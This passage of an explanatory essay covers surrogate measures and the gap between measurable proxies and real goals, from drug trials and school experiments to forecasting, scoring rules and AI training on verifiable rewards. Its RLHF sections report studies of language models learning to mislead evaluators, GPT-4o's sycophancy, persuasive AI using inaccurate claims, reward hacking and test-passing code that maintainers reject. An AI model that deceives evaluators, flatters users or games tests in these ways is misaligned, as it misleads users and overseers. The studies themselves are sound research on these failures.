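|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.5), a difference of roughly 46 deaths per 1,000 people treated. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. In a fuller analysis, they also found more deaths from heart problems other than arrhythmia but still could not explain how the drugs did harm.

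Judged by the surrogate alone, the drugs had succeeded in 75 percent of patients before the main trial began. The extra beats did help predict who would die, but they may have been partly a sign of heart damage, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs also evidently brought dangers of their own. The result applies to patients with mild symptoms or none, and the investigators did not claim to know whether it held for others.

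### How a surrogate index works

A single surrogate can easily miss one of the ways in which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one. Suppose a ministry has run an experiment with smaller classes and wants to know how they will affect the share of pupils who finish school. It would take these steps:

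1. Find older records that include pupils' early test scores and whether they later finished school. Use them to work out how the scores predict finishing.
2. Apply this formula to every pupil in the experiment. The predicted chance of finishing is the pupil's *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average prediction for pupils in small classes with the average for pupils in ordinary ones.

In the simplest version, the estimated effect is

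(weight on mathematics × effect on mathematics score) + (weight on reading × effect on reading score).

Suppose that in the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. Classes that raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3 should then raise the share of students who finish by 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights come from the records, so officials don't have to decide how much each subject matters.

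The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the treated and untreated groups were alike before the treatment, after allowing for their recorded characteristics. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance.
- *Surrogacy*: the early outcomes meet Prentice's condition. If small classes also helped pupils by making them more confident, and neither test score reflected this, the estimate would miss part of the benefit.
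- *Comparability*: people with the same early outcomes and background have the same later prospects in the experiment as in the older records.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets cannot show whether these assumptions hold. If the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, dropping either surrogacy or comparability leaves the data consistent with any effect.

### The test on California's job training

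Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. In the 1980s California ran a programme called Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) to help people on welfare find work. A randomized trial compared participants with people outside the programme, and researchers had nine years of data on their jobs and earnings. In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

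For the test, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results. They used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as their older records, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They then predicted the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters, and compared the prediction with a naive estimate, the average effect seen so far:

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
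|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme got people into work quickly but its advantage then shrank. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper about how companies handle the same problem, calls a short-run effect on a metric an "autosurrogate" when analysts use it to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. A factor of 0.55 would have corrected the naive estimate at six quarters, but nobody could have calculated that factor without the nine-year result.

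Athey and colleagues had the later results, so they could also check the assumptions. Surrogacy looked sound at six quarters, because once they had a person's employment records up to that point, knowing whether the person was in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction of average employment. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years averaged about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with similar records, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If the gap was about the same for treated and untreated people, it would have cancelled out when the two groups were compared, which may be why the estimate was still accurate.

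Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The method's success in Riverside therefore depended on an assumption that a ministry with a new programme could not check. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments. Later researchers could then avoid waiting years for results, but only for kinds of programme that someone had already followed for that long.

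### Fading test scores and adult lives

Early education shows how a surrogate can hide a benefit. In the Perry Preschool project, which began in Michigan in the 1960s, researchers randomly assigned a little over a hundred poor Black children to either a high-quality preschool or a control group. The preschool raised the children's IQ scores, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. Decades later, the people who had attended were more likely to have finished school, earned more on average and had been arrested less often. The study was so small that some of these differences could be due to chance.

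Project STAR, a much larger experiment, randomly assigned thousands of young pupils in Tennessee, and their teachers, to small or ordinary classes in the 1980s. Pupils in the small classes scored higher on tests, but their lead shrank after they returned to ordinary classes. Chetty and other economists later matched the pupils to tax records and found that those from small classes were more likely to have gone to college but did not clearly earn more by their late twenties. They also found that pupils from better kindergarten classes, judged by their classmates' scores, earned more as adults, even though most of their lead in test scores had disappeared by the end of middle school.

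One explanation is that good early classes teach habits, such as effort and self-control, that affect earnings but hardly show up in standardized test scores. Athey and colleagues give this as an example of how surrogacy can fail. A ministry that used test scores at 13 as its only surrogate would have predicted almost no benefit from a good kindergarten, and might have cut the budget.

But scores can also fade when a programme does no lasting good. A more recent randomized study of Tennessee's public preschools found that the early gains disappeared and that the children who attended were doing somewhat worse by sixth grade. The ministry therefore cannot tell from fading scores alone whether its programme will bring later benefits, as Perry did.

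### When people start to pursue the surrogate

A formula fitted to past data describes how people behaved before anyone tried to raise the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that wants to know which advertisements lead to purchases. Its records cover informative advertisements, and people who clicked on those were more likely to buy. If the shop then uses clicks to judge new advertisements, clickbait will do well because it attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Comparability has failed because clicks no longer predict purchases as they did in the records.

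Adding the time people spend on the website to the surrogate should make it harder to manipulate, because someone lured by clickbait will probably leave quickly. For the same reason, Athey and colleagues think that using several tests can reduce teaching to the test. But website designers who are rewarded for time on the site can find ways to raise that too.

A hidden common cause can also mislead people. Suppose keen users of an app both open it often and stay subscribed for years. Frequent use will then predict long subscriptions, but constant notifications may increase use while annoying people so much that they cancel. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases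 where such causes are hidden. Such methods can correct for causes that affected the past data, but not for tricks invented after the data was collected.

Delay makes these failures worse because people find out about them late. A company that changes its product every week based on a surrogate for a nine-year outcome will make about 468 changes before it sees the actual outcome of the first one.

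Companies have nonetheless had some success in pursuing surrogates over shorter periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide how to treat different customers, and checked the results against revenue over 18 months. Choices based on the index did better than choices based on revenue from the first one to six months, which did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) looked back at 200 experiments at Netflix. Of the changes that a surrogate index would have led the company to launch, 79 percent had a clearly positive effect after two months, but the index missed 35 percent of all the changes with such an effect. Two months is much shorter than a childhood, however, and ordinary changes to a website are less likely to make a surrogate misleading than a determined search for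 whatever raises it.

### Forecasts as a substitute for waiting

Another way to avoid waiting is to ask people to forecast the outcome. It is hard to tell from old forecasts how well this works. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score, and that this is often a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. Some old forecasts were precise, though. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 percent too high.

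Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that were up to 25 years old. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They scored each answer with the Brier score,

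(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule had the advantage of using a rate known only afterwards. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

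These results show that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible, but the evidence is thin. The 1988 group had only 13 people, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage rests on few events.

Long-range forecasters also have to add up risk correctly. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a century is

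1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63 percent.

People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

Choosing a policy requires a different kind of forecast, one that predicts the policy's effects. *Forecasting Social Science* examined 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast for each project was a fairly good guide to the actual effect. A ministry could use such forecasts to choose which programmes to test first. The forecasts are a weaker reason to skip the test, especially when the outcome is decades away, because most evidence on how well people forecast effects comes from shorter studies.

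AI developers can avoid some of the wait by training a model to predict outcomes that are already known. They could give it only what people knew in 1997, ask what would happen by 2022 and score its answer at once. They would have to make sure that its earlier training data did not include the outcome, or it might reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. Old records show only the results of choices that people actually made. If the model designs a kind of lesson that no school has tried, there are no records of how much pupils earned after taking it, and the developers must rely on a surrogate or wait for the children to grow up.

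## Truth and genuine understanding

Anyone can score a 25-year forecast after 25 years, and a computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming immediately. But people also want the truth about questions that no event will settle, such as whether a past war was avoidable. When there is no answer to check against, the easiest thing to measure is whether a response convinces people.

### Proper scoring rules

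A scoring rule is *proper* if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, (f − x)², is proper. Suppose Dana believes that Alice will win an election with probability p, but states the probability f. Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what Dana states, and (f − p)² is zero only if she states what she believes. If she believes 70 percent and says so, her expected score is 0.21. It would be worse if she claimed to be certain (0.30) or stated 50 percent (0.25). If Alice wins, Dana's honest forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

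Some reasonable-looking payment schemes reward people for exaggerating their confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether computer programs were correct. Claiming certainty earned $9 for a right judgment and $1 for a wrong one. Claiming 75 percent confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and answering "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75 percent confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers and warned readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities.

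Even a proper scoring rule needs a known outcome to score a prediction against. Historians cannot rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo, so nobody can score a claim that war would have come anyway. A panel of experts could vote on the answer, but the rule would then reward people for predicting the panel's vote, even when the panel is wrong.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honesty without an answer key, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers two questions, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains: what do you believe, and how do you think other people's answers will be distributed? Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

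score for an answer = log (share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the people give an answer. If they had predicted 25 percent, the answer is surprisingly common and scores log 2, or about 0.69. If they had predicted 75 percent, it scores about −0.41.

Honest answers have higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose historians know that either 60 or 30 percent of them consider the First World War avoidable, and that both figures are equally likely. A historian who considers it avoidable will take her own view as evidence for the higher figure. She will think 60 percent is twice as likely as 30, and so expect 50 percent to agree with her on average. A colleague who disagrees will expect only 41 percent to call the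 war avoidable. If the true share is 60 percent, the average prediction is about 46, so "avoidable" is surprisingly common. If the true share is 30 percent, the average prediction is about 43, so "avoidable" is surprisingly rare. Given her odds, the first historian expects to score 0.05 if she is honest and −0.12 if she lies. Her colleague expects 0.03 for honesty and −0.14 for lying.

The method needs a large group because it compares predictions with how often people actually give each answer. Also, answering honestly is a person's best strategy only if everyone else answers honestly. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) criticizes the assumption that people hold the same beliefs after making the same observation, and identifies no situation in which it is reasonable. For example, historians who have read the same archives may still disagree about what their colleagues think.

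An honest answer can still be false. Doctors who sincerely believed in bloodletting would have reported that belief honestly. Prelec and others later showed that the truth can sometimes be found by asking people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, then picking the answer that is more common than predicted. For example, many Americans think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than predicted. But this method works only when some people know the answer and know that others don't, so it would not have helped with bloodletting, when nobody knew.

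### Approval and correctness

AI developers often rely on ratings instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a language model's answers. Engineers train a second model (a *reward model*) to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ratings can rise without the answers becoming more correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60 percent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60 percent of them, overall approval rises to 70 percent, although no more answers are correct.

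Wen and colleagues found this pattern in two kinds of task. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers had answer keys and a large set of program tests, neither of which the evaluators saw.

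| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but the models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not getting lazier. The problem came from the training signal, because when the researchers trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

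These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the evaluators had little time, so we can't infer from the percentages how often current models mislead people. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators usually relied on tests like these. Still, any developer who trains on ratings from people who can't fully check the answers creates the same incentive.

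In 2025 OpenAI ran into a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. An update on April 25 made its underlying model, GPT-4o, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user may well give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan and not discover the mistake until much later.

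*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tries to replace such approval with Prelec's truth serum, which scores each response against a population of 64. This could reduce the reward for telling users what they want to hear. But if the responses come from copies of one model, the copies will probably share many false beliefs, and the score cannot correct an error they all make sincerely.

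### Persuasion and accuracy

Christiano gives persuading people, as opposed to helping them find out what is true, as one example of a goal that is easy to measure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner, either an AI system or a person, tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

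People who talked to the debaters moved 8.3 points further toward the proposal than people who had a neutral chat. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, the average number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it.

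Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

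Whether more persuasive models are less accurate depends on how developers make them persuasive. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A persuasive model can therefore be truthful, but a developer who optimizes only for persuasion has little reason to expect truthfulness, because listeners do not penalize false claims. The evidence that accuracy makes no difference to persuasion is only correlational, because the researchers did not vary accuracy at random.

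The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people questioned again five to ten months later. It was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect.

### Physics students who know the formula

A person may believe something true without understanding it. Roughly, people understand a subject when they grasp how its parts depend on one another, so that they can explain it, apply it to new cases and work out what would happen if something changed. A pupil who gives a correct answer from memory, or who feels that everything makes sense, may still be unable to do these things.

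When a heavy truck hits a small car, each exerts the same force on the other, according to Newton's third law. Many students who can recite the law still think the truck pushes harder. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test built around such mistakes. On each question, students choose between the Newtonian answer and tempting commonsense alternatives, with almost no calculation. Physics professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw their own students' results.

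In regular high-school physics classes in Arizona, 612 students averaged 27 percent before the course and 48 percent after it. Hestenes and colleagues treat 80 percent as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms. Even at Harvard, students in the regular course averaged 77 percent afterward. Hestenes later reported that nearly 80 percent of students in introductory college courses could state Newton's third law at the start, but fewer than 15 percent fully understood it at the end.

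Students can do well in physics exams for years and still have such gaps. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students about why things float, and only two really understood it. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from differences in pressure. Buoyancy gets little attention in physics courses, so these interviews are weaker evidence about the students' grasp of topics their courses covered well.

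### Feeling that one has learned

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared students' impressions of a physics class with what they had learned. The study included almost 150 Harvard students, according to The Hechinger Report. After 11 weeks of ordinary teaching, the researchers randomly assigned half the class to a polished lecture and the other half to an active session, in which students worked on problems in groups. Both groups covered the same material, and they swapped methods for a second topic.

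After each session, students said how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. They learned more from the active sessions but felt they had learned more from the lectures. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers says that people can mistake the effort of deep learning for a sign of poor learning. A university that chose its teaching methods by asking students after each class how much they felt they had learned could end up with the worse method.

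The feeling is not always misleading. In a similar randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. These students were further along in their education, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers reports that course evaluations at Harvard rose after whole courses switched to active methods, so students' first impressions may become more accurate after a few weeks of experience.

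### Teachers who raise current scores

An exam may measure learning better than students' feelings do, but what it measures may not last. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus sat the same exams, and professors shared the marking, so a lenient professor could not inflate the grades. Students then had to take later courses in mathematics and engineering, so Carrell and West could estimate each calculus professor's effect on scores both in calculus and in the later courses.

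The professors' rankings by current calculus scores and by later scores had a correlation of −0.68, so professors whose students did best in calculus tended to have students who did worse later. Less experienced professors did better on current scores, and senior ones did better on later scores. Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised current scores and lower ratings to those who raised later ones. The professor who ranked last for later scores was sixth in student ratings and seventh for current scores.

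The −0.68 makes the trade-off look more certain than it is. The estimated covariance between the two effects is −0.0004, which implies a correlation of about −0.15 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects are also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus scores added about 0.6 percentage points to a student's mark. There is good evidence that raising current scores did not bring lasting gains, and weaker evidence that it did harm. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to the test while others taught more broadly, but Carrell and West could only speculate about this.

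### An AI tutor and an unaided test

AI tools can widen the gap between what students produce and what they learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost reports that the trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. During practice, one group could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second had a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only its usual materials. Everyone then took a test without AI.

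| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success. The students also misjudged their learning. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think it had made them learn less, and those who used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the test.

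Hints removed the harm in the trial, which shows that a tool's design matters. The trial had few sessions and used a model that is now old, so it does not rule out that AI tutoring can help. Newer work raises similar concerns but is less settled. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper not yet peer-reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

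### Potemkin understanding

Machines, like people, can pass tests without understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) gives a further reason why tests designed for people may be invalid for language models: the models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. An exam can cover a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. The paper calls a set of questions *keystones* if any person who answers them all correctly must have the concept right. A model has a "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystones correctly but misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would. For example, a model may correctly explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, and then complete a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme.

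One objection is that explaining and doing are separate skills in people too. A critic may explain fugues well without being able to write one. The physics results strengthen this objection, because students who could state Newton's third law failed to apply it, so the definition was not a keystone for them either. To show that a model's failures are specific to machines, researchers would need to give people the same tasks and find that those who pass the keystones rarely fail the rest.

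A second objection is that failure rates go out of date quickly. A model that checks its own draft may catch the bad rhyme, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But neither objection justifies inferring understanding from a good exam score. Someone still has to show that the model would also correctly answer the questions the exam leaves out.

### Is there anything beyond the tests?

In all these studies, researchers detected a lack of understanding by giving another test, whether the exams in the Air Force Academy's later courses or the test the Turkish students took without AI. This suggests that understanding may be nothing more than good performance on a wide enough set of tests. Hestenes and colleagues come close to this view when they write that only a true Newtonian gives a "consistent pattern" of Newtonian answers, apart from an occasional lapse.

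In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any conversational test within that length, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are, and the same seems true of understanding.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be far too large. Even a problem with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion versions (2^30). The table would need a separate entry for each version, which someone who has grasped the rule can do without. If a system with limited memory does well on many versions it has never encountered, it has probably found something like the rule. Success on a wide range of new problems can therefore be strong evidence of understanding, though Block is right that understanding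 doesn't consist in passing tests.

The problems have to be new. Carrell and West cite a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to base teachers' pay on tests with entirely new questions each time, so that drilling old ones would bring no reward. It is harder to be sure that a question is new to a language model, because its training data may include something very similar. The range of problems needed also depends on who is taking the test. Physicists have learned from decades of teaching which mistakes students make, so Hestenes and colleagues could write a wrong answer to catch each one. Researchers know much less about how language models go wrong, so the same score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

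## Rewards a computer can check and where AI skill concentrates

Premise 2 of the four-premise argument is that AI optimization is strongest where someone can check the results easily and often. Checking is easiest when no person has to do it. A *verifier* is a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer is correct, such as a script that compares a pupil's final number with an answer key. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that comes from a verifier instead of human opinion. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training with verifiable rewards has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

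### How a model learns from marked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a popular version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A verifier marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the key. In programming, it runs the code on a set of tests.
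3. The training software works out how far each mark is above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change.

The score in step 3 is

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's mark, m is the group's mean mark and s is the standard deviation of the marks. Suppose a model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If 7 of the 8 had been correct, each correct answer would have scored only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65, so a rare result counts for more than a common one.

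If all eight answers get the same mark, none is above or below the average, and the group has almost no effect on the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this is true however many answers were wrong. Questions that are far too hard or far too easy therefore teach the model very little. A model that solves a question one time in four will still fail all eight attempts about 10 percent of the time.

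Researchers are still revising the formula. *VERPO* (2026) leaves out the division by s, which would give the two kinds of answer +0.75 and −0.25. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that comparing answers with their group's average gives a biased estimate of how good they are.

DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, so the verifiers marked more than 5 million answers. A person who marked one a minute would need over 40 years of full-time work. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This training included no worked solutions and no marking of the model's reasoning, so a correct number reached by a faulty argument earned the same accuracy reward as one reached by a sound argument.

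A reward model is less dependable because it has to learn from people's opinions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual approach, in which people compare pairs of answers and the reward model gives each answer a score r. The scores should fit

P(person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Item response models use the same curve for pupils and test questions. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. The comparisons are also noisy, and people disagree. A language model that trains against the scores for long enough may find answers that the reward model overrates. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. For this reason, DeepSeek used no reward models for mathematics and programming.

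### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from such results. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for most people would take years.

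His *verifier's law* states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. A competition mathematics problem meets most of them, and advice on whether to change careers meets hardly any:

| Condition | Mathematics problem | Career advice |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | There is one correct answer | People weigh money and music differently |
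| Fast: checking takes seconds | A script compares two numbers | The results take years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | A computer can mark thousands of answers | Each person can follow only one career at a time |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | The answer key is rarely wrong | Luck also affects how a career turns out |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Answers are only right or wrong | Ratings of satisfaction give a rough ranking |

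Wei notes that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) fail the fifth condition, but averaging over many questions gives a finer score. The condition matters most for very hard problems. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the training software gets no information it can use to improve the model, just as a combination lock that stays shut doesn't show whether a guess was close.

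Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. The environment a model practises in has to be *resettable*, so the model can start a new attempt, *efficient*, so it can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so an automatic process can score each one. Efficiency and rewardability overlap with Wei's conditions, but resettability adds a new one. A company could score a negotiation by the price it gets, but it can't restart the negotiation from scratch with a real customer, who will remember the last attempt.

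As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks have difficulty becoming popular, which weakens this evidence. If researchers rarely build tests for tasks that are hard to check, a list of solved benchmarks will contain few such tasks whether or not AI is good at them. The word "proportional" is also too exact, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. The law is more useful as a rule of thumb about where progress will be fastest. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check.

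### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Scores on checkable work have risen quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software and tests check the result, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that models trained without a verifier on open-ended writing, such as essays, tend to produce fluent but poor text, which people increasingly call "AI slop". But there is no agreed measure of good writing, so it is hard to say how much more slowly models have improved at it.

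A better comparison judges the same piece of work in both ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 code changes covering 95 of the problems. Five AI models wrote the changes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2025).

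The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. For the main results, they reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. To check whether this was fair, METR had maintainers review some of the changes that had failed, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 problems.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent or fussy. METR therefore gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. It then expressed every model's result as a share of that figure:

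adjusted score = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68.

If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

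Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed tests meant to catch such failures. The gap also affects METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take people similar amounts of time.

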